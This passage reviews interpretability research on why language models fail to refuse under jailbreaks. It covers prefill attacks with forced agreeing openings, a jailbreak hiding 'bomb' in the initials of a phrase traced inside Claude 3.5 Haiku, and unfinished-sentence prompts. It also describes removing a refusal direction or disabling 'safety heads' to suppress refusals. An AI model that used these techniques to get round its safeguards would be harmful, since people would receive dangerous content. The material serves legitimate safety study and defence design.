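Only the last column of the table distinguishes the two explanations, and filling it in requires intervening on the model's internal state. The researcher also has to measure the scores directly rather than count refusals, because a model that has mostly stopped refusing will refuse very few requests in a sample of 100, so the count has little room to fall.

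## A dissection of the prefill attack in small open models

Kwon, an independent researcher, intervened on the internal states of small models during a prefill attack and measured how often this restored refusal. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model whose refusals fell from 100% to 3%. Kwon repeated the main experiments on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini and took simpler measurements on two other models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The forced opening was a generic three-word phrase of agreement. Unless noted otherwise, the models chose the highest-scoring token at each step, and an output counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

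### Harm recognition on the requests that flip

A probe at the last token of the prompt gave each request a harm score between 0 and 1. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 for those it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless requests. Across the four models, the average for answered harmful requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

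The architecture guarantees part of this result, since forced words cannot alter the states at the prompt. The comparison between answered and refused requests is also weaker than it looks. The attack flipped 97 of 100 requests, so the two groups consist largely of the same requests with the same internal states. Kwon did have to measure whether the harm reading was strong in the first place. The scores rule out the possibility that the attack worked only on requests the model barely recognised as harmful.

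A probe trained on these two collections could have learned to detect alarming words instead of harm, so Kwon tested it on XSTest, a benchmark whose safe questions sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The probe's scores averaged 0.21 on the safe questions and 0.49 on the unsafe ones. The probe responds to harm, but it is tuned to AdvBench's phrasing and gives much lower scores to harmful requests worded differently. Training it on a second source of harmful requests raised its scores on unsafe questions but also raised false alarms on the safe ones from 12% to 64%.

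Refusal depended more on whether a request was harmful than on whether it contained trigger words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 240 AdvBench requests, half of which contained a trigger word. Because a 100% refusal rate could hide an effect of trigger words, Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of those without, and only 12% of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

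### Where a restored harm signal brings refusal back

If the forced words keep the harm reading from reaching the response, putting it back there should restore some refusals. Kwon tested this by adding the harm direction, along which the probe's score rises, to the model's layer 12 states at 22 positions. These were the four forced tokens and the 18 generated tokens that followed.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal under attack |
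|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| All 22 positions | 41% |
| First half (forced words and about seven generated tokens) | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the response only | 9% |
| All 22 positions, at half strength | 0% |

Full strength over the first half of the positions worked as well as full strength over all of them. Half strength at every position adds the same total as full strength over half of them, but it worked less well (last row), so the total isn't what matters. Each position seems to need a minimum amount.

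Any push of that size disturbs the model, so Kwon also added random directions of equal length. In one test, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while 24 random directions restored 14% on average and one restored 60%. When Kwon fitted the harm direction on 200 requests and tested it on 100 others, it restored 42%, against 13% for random directions. Part of the effect is therefore specific to harm, but disturbance alone could account for roughly 30% of the refusals that the harm direction restored.

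Kwon calls the first half an early response window, but in a follow-up experiment, adding the harm direction only to generated tokens restored at most 3%. Adding it to the forced words and the onset restored 10%, and extending it over about the first seven generated tokens restored 57%. The signal apparently has to be present at the forced words and continue for several tokens, plausibly because later positions attend to the forced words, so a harm signal stored there reaches all of them.

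The second half of the stretch contains no forced words, and the early generated tokens also did almost nothing without them. The 6% result for the second half therefore doesn't establish that late tokens matter less than early ones. A fair comparison would combine the forced words with only the late tokens, and Kwon does not report one. The "late" tokens also start at about the eighth generated token, whereas a full harmful answer may run to hundreds or thousands.

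The same push restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer opening that promised detailed instructions. We would expect this pattern if two influences compete, because a fixed push could overcome a weak commitment but not a strong one. The effect is also fragile, since restoration fell from 50% to 21% when the model sampled its tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

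### Transplanting the model's own refusing state

A single direction is a crude substitute for everything that changes inside a model when it refuses. Kwon therefore recorded the model's average state over the early generated tokens in two conditions, once while it refused plain requests and once while it complied under attack. The difference between the averages,

d = s_plain − s_attack,

captures the whole shift from complying to refusing at that layer. Kwon estimated d on 260 requests and added it during attacks on 100 others.

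The transplant restored refusal to 74% when applied over the first half of the response, 78% over the whole response, and 13% at the onset alone. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Results for Phi-3-mini were nearly the same, with 69% refusal for the first half and 2% for the random vector. On harmless requests with the same forced opening, the transplant raised refusal only from 12% to 18%.

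The restoration is large and passed its control, but it is weaker evidence about why the attack succeeds than the percentage suggests. In the plain runs, the model was already writing a refusal when Kwon recorded its state, so the vector d contains traces of that refusal as well as whatever led to it. Adding d shows that the early response can still be turned into a refusal after the forced words, but not that the forced words work by removing d.

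### Cutting attention to the forced words

To test how the forced words keep the model complying, Kwon prevented the early generated tokens from reading them. In attention, each earlier position j receives a score sⱼ, and its share of the total is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding ln(1 − λ) to the score of a forced word multiplies exp(sⱼ) by 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the connection to that word disappears, and the remaining shares scale up to sum to one. Kwon made this cut in every layer for the first nine steps of generation.

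Removing attention from any position might disrupt a model's output, and some positions receive far more attention than others. The forced words received only about 8% on average, much less than some formatting tokens. To control for this, Kwon cut the attention to other prompt tokens that together received almost exactly the same share. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model and for the base model from before its chat and safety training.

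| Attention removed | Chat model: refusal | Chat model: harmful content | Base model: harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% |
| Forced words, early steps | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Forced words, late steps | 4% | 53% | 61% |
| Other prompt tokens, equal share, early steps | 1% | 50% | 64% |

The early cut made the chat model refuse 21 more requests in every 100, while the matched control and the late cut had no effect. This is better evidence for an early window than the position test, because both cuts targeted the same forced words and differed only in when they applied. On harmless requests, the early cut raised refusal from 0% to 4%. In Phi-3-mini, refusal rose from 1% to 25%, compared with 1% under the matched control.

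Cutting the connection throughout the response lowered harmful content to 3% but raised refusals only to 29%. So at least 68% of the outputs were neither refusals nor recognisably harmful.

The cut also cannot affect the first generated token. The model computes the scores for that token at the last forced word, before there is any generated token whose attention could be cut. The experiment therefore tests only how the harmful answer continues after its first generated token.

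Other attacks depend on different connections. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made similar cuts in Gemma2-2B during attacks that append an optimised string of nonsense to the request. The only cut that consistently defeated these attacks was to the connection from the nonsense string to the formatting tokens just before the reply. That connection remained the most important even when they also forced an agreeing opening. A nonsense suffix therefore takes effect mostly before the first word of the reply, where a prefill attack cannot change anything.

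### Why the base model matters

The influence of the forced words has two possible explanations. One is active suppression, in which the words switch off or inhibit a safety mechanism that would otherwise stop the answer. The other is passive continuation, in which the model continues the words as it would any other text.

The base model helps separate these explanations because it hasn't had safety training. If the forced words work mainly by suppressing a safety mechanism, cutting the connection to them should have little effect in the base model, which has no such mechanism. If they work by supplying text to continue, the cut should weaken the harmful answer in both models, and the models should differ mainly in what they write instead.

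The second prediction held. The cut lowered harmful content by 39 percentage points in the base model and by 33 in the chat model, while the matched control left both almost unchanged. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the same cut lowered harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the control lowered it only to 66%. Because the effect is no larger in the chat model, active suppression can explain little of it.

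The chat and base models behave differently once the harmful answer weakens. Kwon measured how much probability the early cut took from the compliant continuation and what fraction of it went to words that begin a refusal. The fraction was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. Safety training therefore adds a tendency towards refusal that the base model largely lacks. The amounts are small, though. The compliant continuation lost 5.6 percentage points in the chat model, of which about 1.3 went to refusal words, and 17 points in the base model, of which about 0.5 did. The measurement also can't show whether this tendency comes from a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or whether refusal is just the chat model's next most likely reply.

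The argument assumes that the base model has no refusal mechanism of its own. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post, tested three base models in chat-like formats and found that they refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average. Commenters on the post quoted the technical report for Qwen2, which states that the developers mixed instruction data into pretraining. Qwen2.5 is the next generation of that family, so its base model may well have learned something about refusing. Kwon prompted it with plain text without a chat format, and the 0.03 suggests that whatever it had learned had little effect there. A base model trained only on older web text would be a cleaner control.

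Forced words influence the output through the MLPs as well as through attention. An MLP works on a single position and never reads the forced words directly, but they change the input it receives. Kwon captured the MLP inputs from a run with the attention cut and put them into an otherwise unchanged attack run. The probability of the compliant continuation fell by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for the controls. The probability of refusal words barely rose in either model. The early MLPs therefore carry the same general tendency to continue, and the chat model's small pull towards refusal must come from elsewhere.

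A similar competition occurs even when the reply contains no harmful words. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous knowledge. The model often refused some of them when answering in its own words, but almost never when it had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then disabled ten attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that push the model towards an answer letter. On questions that the model mostly refused in the open format, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had no such effect. Refusal recovered only slightly, as in Kwon's experiment, but here it recovered because a competing answer had become weaker.

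### Results that failed their controls

Kwon lists every control in the study with its verdict, and about a third did not pass. Three of those that failed would have been impressive findings had they passed.

The most dramatic case was the full-state patching mentioned earlier, which restored refusal to 100% even when the transplanted state came from harmless prompts. Zhang and Nanda had already found tentative evidence that some ways of altering a model's input push the model outside its normal range, and they suspected that conclusions drawn from such runs are unreliable.

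Kwon also measured how strongly the state at the start of the reply pointed along the harm direction. The value fell from 2.80 without the attack to 0.22 with it. It fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon opened the reply to the same harmful requests with a harmless phrase introducing a fun fact. The measurement mostly reflects which words occupy that position, so it can't show whether the attack's forced words suppress harm recognition or where refusal fails.

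The third was steering, which here means adding the harm direction at every position, including the prompt. It restored 58% of refusals to harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. When the same direction was added only in the response, at the same layer and strength, the figures were 48% and 12%. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt makes the model read that prompt as harmful, whereas adding it later doesn't change how the model has already read the prompt. Response-only steering was still sensitive to strength. At one and a half times the strength, the model refused 74% of harmful and 28% of harmless requests, and at twice the strength its output became incoherent.

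### No single part to blame

Kwon also looked for a component that refusal depends on. Disabling any one of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads left its refusal rate on plain harmful requests at 100%. So did disabling all the heads in one middle layer. Disabling the first attention layer ended the refusals, but only because the model produced gibberish. Kwon did not test individual neurons in the MLPs, so a compact mechanism could still exist there.

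Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, reached a different result in two 7-billion-parameter chat models. They studied a related attack that moves an invitation to continue from inside the user's turn to just after it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded more often when they disabled certain heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they disabled others, which they called continuation heads. The attack normally succeeded on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered that to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

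The two findings can both be right. Kwon disabled heads while the model was refusing plain requests, when it favored refusal by a wide margin. If each head contributes a little, disabling one reduces that margin without changing the outcome. Deng and colleagues intervened during an attack, when the model may have been close to switching between refusal and compliance on many requests, so a small change could decide the outcome. Their safety heads may therefore influence refusal without being necessary for it. The models and attacks also differ, so confirming this explanation would require testing Kwon's heads under a weak forced opening.

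### How far the results reach

Kwon did all this work alone, on models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Kwon fixed the predictions and main comparisons of the attention experiment before running it, and published the code. But the full set of interventions covers only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

The attack also works on somewhat larger models. It lowered refusal from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters. The effect of cutting attention carried over only in part. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting early attention to the forced words lowered harmful content from 16% to 0%, compared with 23% in the control, but refusal fell slightly, from 24% to 20%. This fits the idea that the forced words sustain the answer and that refusal is only one of the things a model may do when their influence weakens. It also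 means that the main reported rise in refusal, from 3% to 24%, may be particular to small models.

Matching refusal phrases is a crude test, so Kwon also checked 50 attacked outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 contained coherent harmful material, so the fall to 3% is real. Phrase matching is less reliable when the harm direction has been restored, because many of the outputs counted as compliance were evasions, such as a promised guide with no real information. The restoration figures therefore probably understate how often the model avoided causing harm.

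### Which condition the evidence favours

These results do not fit an absent constraint, because the harm reading is strong and refusal returns selectively for harmful requests. After the forced opening, the constraint was decisive only for the few requests that the models still refused. The remaining possibilities are that the models don't use the harm information, although it is readable, or that they use it but other influences outweigh it.

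The evidence favours the second. When the opening was weaker, requests with a stronger harm reading were more likely to end in refusal. When Kwon cut the connection to the forced words, refusal rose by 21 points for harmful requests and by 4 for harmless ones, though Kwon tested only 24 harmless requests. So something about the request's harmfulness must still have affected the output once the forced words had less influence. In the earlier notation, the forced words mainly raise g, the lead of the harmful continuation, above c, the constraint's contribution.

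The constraint probably gets weaker too. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked the harm and refusal signals token by token through forced openings in several models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used a method that translates an internal state into the words it makes more likely, and set the average for harmless requests to zero. Both signals faded as the opening went on. By its end, the refusal signal was close to the harmless average, while the harm signal stayed above it and remained detectable as the model wrote freely. A measure built from refusal words will fall almost automatically when those words become less likely, so this doesn't reveal the cause. But it does suggest that c shrinks while g grows, and a constraint whose contribution shrinks to zero is unused rather than outweighed.

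Some attacks that reword the request also leave a readable harm signal in the response. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this signal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models were writing harmful answers, even when the rewording had hidden the harm at the prompt. They conclude that the signal arrives too late to change the course of the answer. However, they built their harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a harmful answer will score highly on it because of the words it contains. The same problem undermined Kwon's measurement at the start of the reply.

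None of these studies removed the harm information during a prefill attack and measured whether the harmful continuation's lead grew. Kwon added harm information and weakened its competitor, but either intervention could activate a constraint that had been inactive under the full attack. "Causally used but outweighed" is the best-supported description of these small models, but confidence in it is only moderate because of this gap, and the constraint's remaining contribution after a strong opening may be close to zero.

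## A jailbreak traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model starts its reply without a clear reading of what the user is asking for. The model still writes the whole reply itself, unlike in a prefill attack, where the request is plain but the attacker tampers with the reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a disguised-request jailbreak inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

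The request hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a meaningless phrase and told Haiku to explain right away how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, wrote one sentence of partial instructions, and began its next sentence by declining to give details. When the researchers asked directly how to make a bomb, Haiku refused from the first word.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one tends to serve many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a rhyme or a harmful request. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

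An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token and which of them activated or inhibited each other. The researchers drop the features that contribute little and group those with similar meanings. Because the graph describes the substitute model and not Haiku itself, it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works. To test it, they turn groups of features up or down in Haiku and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

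Two limitations of the method matter here. The substitute doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, and the graph represents the difference as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The graph also copies Haiku's attention patterns (how much each position draws on earlier ones) without explaining how they arise.

### How the hidden word gets into the reply

When the question is direct, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb. These activate more general features for harmful requests, which promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

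In the graph for the disguised request, by contrast, several groups of features work in parallel, each taking the initial of one word and raising the score of outputs with that letter in the right place. Their contributions combine into "bomb" only in the output scores, and the graph contains no feature for the assembled word before that point. The model had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which fits this account.

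Features related to harmful requests and refusals were therefore only weakly active when Haiku began its reply. Two of them were at about 2% of their level when Haiku was asked the question directly, and a less specific refusal feature was at 30%.

Once Haiku had written the word, the word became input for the next forward pass, and features for bombs and explosives became active. Haiku still didn't refuse. The two most plausible harm-related features reached only 30% and 10% of their level when the question was asked directly. Haiku then began a sentence by restating the request. In the graphs, those words came mostly from copying and grammar.

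Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet combined the topic, bombs, with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb at the point where Haiku had just written the word "bomb". The probability that the next sentence would open with "I", as in a refusal, rose from a negligible level to 85%. Features that respond to bombs in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%, however strongly the researchers activated them. This comparison is good evidence that Haiku didn't refuse at that point because it had not combined the topic with the request. It doesn't show that activating the feature at a normal level would have been enough to produce a refusal, because the researchers set it to ten times the level it reached later in the reply.

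### Why the refusal comes at the end of a sentence

By the time Haiku had restated the request, the features for making a bomb were at about 80% of their level under the direct question. Yet the model usually went on to comply. Its chance of declining changed sharply over the next few words:

| Point in the reply | Chance of declining from there |
|---|---|
| After the hidden word | negligible |
| After the restated request | about 5% |
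| After the verb that opens the instructions | about 30% |
| Within the list of ingredients | under 1% at each word |
| After the full stop | about 83% |

These figures mix next-word probabilities with shares of sampled completions, so only the large differences mean much. Those differences seem to depend on the grammar. After the verb, Haiku can still name something vague and decline within the same sentence. After the first ingredient, nearly every grammatical continuation is another ingredient. After the full stop, Haiku can easily switch to refusing.

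According to the graph, features for harmful requests combine with features that mark a new sentence to promote "However", the most likely first word after the full stop. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused, but more bluntly, with the probability of "However" falling from 59% to 7% and that of "I" rising from 12% to 81%. When they let attention respond to the change instead, the refusal disappeared, and a word that continued the instructions had a probability of 98%.

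So the new-sentence features do affect refusal, but mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph cannot explain. They may help the model draw on earlier positions that hold information about harm, but Lindsey and colleagues did not trace that step.

The researchers also tested the role of punctuation by changing the prompt. If refusal depends on reaching the end of a sentence, a reply without punctuation should delay it. Asking for no punctuation made the jailbreak "somewhat more effective", and in the example they give, Haiku continues the instructions without declining. They report no success rate, so this test is weaker evidence than the internal interventions.

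### Late recognition, then recognition outweighed

The reply contains two separate failures. Haiku had not pieced together that the user wanted help making a bomb until it restated the request. A stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests would have helped little before then, because the request barely registered as harmful. After the restatement, the model had that information, but its tendency to finish the sentence outweighed it.

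The evidence for the second failure is a little weaker. Lindsey and colleagues report no intervention that removed the harm features mid-sentence. Removing them would have shown directly whether they were suppressing the harmful continuation. The term "outweighed" is based on the graph, which shows refusal and compliance competing after the restated request, and on the small remaining chance of refusal.

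In the earlier notation, g − c is about 2.9 at a 5% chance of refusal and about −1.6 at an 83% chance, assuming that refusing and continuing are the only options. The full stop and the words before it therefore lowered g − c by about 4.5, even though the features for making a bomb were already strong. Part of this drop must come from a fall in g, since a finished sentence no longer needs completing. The attention experiment suggests that c rose as well.

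A start-only check cannot explain this reply, because the refusal comes after the harmful sentence. An every-step check fits only loosely, because the check's strength depends so much on grammar. Suppose a model could stop only at the beginning of a sentence. With 20-token sentences, a 33% chance of stopping at each beginning would let 1.8% of 200-token answers finish, the same as the every-step check in the toy model. But the model would complete every sentence it began, and one sentence can be enough to reveal a dangerous detail.

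### What a single trace can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. The trace shows that late recognition and grammatical pressure can both delay a refusal in a commercial model, but not how often they do. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The result also depends on the exact wording. When the researchers replaced one word of the phrase with another starting with the same letter, Haiku became very likely to refuse right after restating the request. Haiku is two years old, and the trace cannot show whether current models behave the same way at the ends of sentences.

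A failed version of the same jailbreak shows the risk of generalising from the successful one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, examined a request that spelled out "bomb" in separate letters. Haiku refused immediately, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. When the researchers used the same spelling to ask how to detect a bomb, Haiku refused that harmless question too, wrongly describing it as a request to create explosives. It answered the detection question in full when the initials of the original phrase concealed the word.

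The team could not find what triggered this refusal, because the graph led back mostly to error nodes, but it was not the harmfulness of the request. They did find that grammar can also sustain a refusal. Once Haiku had written that it does not provide something, the sentence needed an object, and the features for bombs and for refusing together supplied a forbidden one. When the researchers suppressed the refusing features, the sentence ended with bomb detection, which the user had asked about.

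### Unfinished sentences in open models

Other researchers have found delayed refusals across many more requests. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2025) replaced the question mark in each of 210 harmful questions with a comma and the first few words of an answer. Another model judged whether the continuation was harmful and whether a refusal followed.

| Model | Complete question: any harmful text | Unfinished sentence: harmful text only | Unfinished sentence: harmful text, then refusal |
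|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9% | 41% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 12% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 4% | 26% |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, most continuations with a harmful beginning ended in a refusal, as Haiku's reply did. A test that checked only for a refusal somewhere in the output would count these cases as safe.

In a follow-up, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found that refusals usually came after the unfinished sentence had ended. This is weak evidence by itself, because a refusal is normally a separate sentence. They also ran a more informative test, in which they scaled the activity of neurons correlated with sentence endings in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Doubling that activity produced more immediate refusals than reducing it to a quarter. Quadrupling it produced fewer refusals and more unrelated text. Ending the sentence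 early can therefore make a model refuse sooner, but only when the activity is scaled within a narrow range.

Some sample outputs read as if the model were still writing the user's message. The models may have been running without the usual chat format, which could itself have weakened refusal.

### Attention heads for continuation and safety

The safety heads and continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B-Chat show this competition in more detail. To find them, the researchers copied one head's activity at a time from a run where the invitation to continue came after the user's turn into a run where it came inside that turn. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's output probabilities. Averaged over 100 samples, most heads made little difference, and the heads with larger effects were concentrated in layers 15–17 and 25–27.

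The researchers then switched off the influential heads during attacks and named each one by its effect on the number of harmful replies.

| Heads switched off in Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads | 34.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads | 15.6% | 58.0% |

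The direction of these effects follows from how the researchers named the heads, so the sizes and the random control are more informative. Random heads made almost no difference, which shows that the effects are specific to the named heads. But without the three continuation heads, the attack still worked on more than two thirds as many AdvBench requests as with them, so much of the tendency to continue must come from other parts of the model.

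Deng and colleagues also tested whether the safety heads help the model recognise harm or carry out a refusal. They asked the model whether each request was harmful, so a habit of refusing would not help it correctly answer "yes" to harmful requests. Without its safety heads, Llama-2-7B-Chat identified 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified 97.1% with or without its safety heads. Amplifying those heads fivefold lowered its rate to 44.6%, apparently because they pushed the model towards "no".

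The researchers conclude that the heads mainly support recognition in Llama and refusal in Qwen. For Qwen, removing the heads gives better evidence than amplifying them, because strong amplification can disrupt a model in other ways. The two failures in Haiku's reply may therefore depend on different components, and strengthening "the safety heads" could address a different failure in each model.

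The team also turned the competition into a defence. For each token, the model computes its scores three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. The final scores are

z = z_normal + α(z_safety − z_continuation)

where α sets the strength of the correction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered harmful replies on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%. The researchers compared values of α on the same benchmark, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

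All these replies stop after 32 tokens. A reply that complied for one sentence and then refused, as Haiku's did, could count as a successful attack if it was cut off before the refusal. The experiments therefore show which heads influence the first sentence or so of a reply, but not whether they affect a refusal that comes later.

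## Within a single token: where harm is read and where refusal is written

The delays in Haiku's reply occurred across tokens. Within a single token, the model has a fixed number of layers in which to turn what it detects in a request into a higher score for a refusal word.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal inside 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and position, they computed

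r = (average state for harmful instructions) − (average state for harmless instructions)

From these candidates they kept one direction per model, the one whose removal best stopped refusals and whose addition best caused them.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced those refusals, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous". Removing the direction did little other damage. With the removal built into the weights, the largest model of each family scored within 1.5 points of its original on three general benchmarks.

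Refusal therefore depends on information along this direction. The experiment doesn't show when the model uses that information, because the direction was removed at every layer and position at once. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction, which they built from harmful and harmless prompts, could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

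Some of the late layers' contribution affects only how a refusal is worded. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two refusal components in Gemma-2-9B, one that affects the output from layer 9 onwards and one that affects it only from layer 20. Removing the later component at layer 31 turned first-person refusals into impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

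*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates recognition of harm from refusal by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. Both positions can draw on the full instruction, yet chat models refused far less when the researchers left out the formatting tokens between them.

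The model's mistakes, when it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, show whether its internal states are grouped by harmfulness or by the model's response. At the end of the instruction, the states for accepted harmful requests were close to those for refused harmful requests, so the grouping followed harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those for accepted harmless requests, so the grouping followed whether the model accepted or refused.

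Each position has a different direction, and in Llama 2 the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

| Request in question | Normal answer | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
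|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Reversed: No | Added: No |

The harm direction changes the answer as a changed judgement would, but the refusal direction pushes towards "No" even when that answer labels a harmful request harmless. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The reply conceded that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words.

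The separation has held up better than some of the causal evidence for it. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a rerun that matched its strength to that of a random direction.

Readings at the end of the instruction also need careful interpretation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the reading along the harm direction depended on which token ended the instruction.

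Another kind of experiment varies the model's depth. Recurrent-depth models pass each token through the same block of layers several times, so researchers can make them shallower without retraining. According to *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its harm detection after one loop but only 16% of its refusal gap, a measure of refusal behaviour. After two loops, it kept all of its harm detection and 78% of the gap.

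Refusal fell faster than harm detection in all three models tested, but faster than general task ability in only one. So refusal needs more computation than harm detection does, but it may not need more than other tasks.

### A harm signal added once, and added at every token

Sarvam-30B has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is more likely to comply with a harmful request in an Indian language than in English. Kompella and Mahajan argue that this gap does not come from a failure to detect harm. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.90. Recognition was stronger in English, though. The English direction was at least one and a half times as long as the others, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate on English prompts.

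The researchers also compared the model's internal states when it refused with its states when it complied. The difference was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The angle suggests that refusal involves more than a stronger harm signal. The growth in length is weaker evidence for this, because internal states often get larger with depth.

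Kompella and Mahajan added the harm signal at layer 10, in the middle of the stack, and tracked a refusal word through the remaining layers with a logit lens. A logit lens converts an intermediate state into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. If later layers simply converted the harm signal into a refusal, adding it should raise the refusal word's score at the output. The table gives the natural logarithms of the word's probabilities.

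| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| Harm signal added at layer 10 | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Change | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The paper describes the gain as decaying within about two layers, but by these figures it was almost intact at layer 12. Most of the decay came after that, and the gain was gone by the output. Adding the signal at several layers in the same pass didn't carry it into the last four layers either.

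Adding the same signal at every generated token did restore refusal in 65% of harmful cases, and it stopped only 4% of harmless answers. In a separate sweep, the repeated signal worked better when added at earlier layers, restoring refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Adding it later seems to leave too few layers to act on it.

Repetition could work because later positions attend to the altered states at earlier ones, or because the signal changes which words the model writes in its reasoning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these routes, but small effects can add up through either, like the small chances of stopping in the toy model.

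This favours the view that the model carries its decision across tokens, but the two tests are hard to compare because the single-pass test measured the next word and the repeated test measured the finished response. At the output of the single pass, a refusal word had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so no modest push could have made it likely. Sarvam-30B may never begin a refusal at that step. Kompella and Mahajan report no run in which they added the signal once and then let the model continue writing freely, so a brief signal might sometimes be enough. Their second model doesn't write out its reasoning, so the finding about repetition comes from Sarvam-30B alone.

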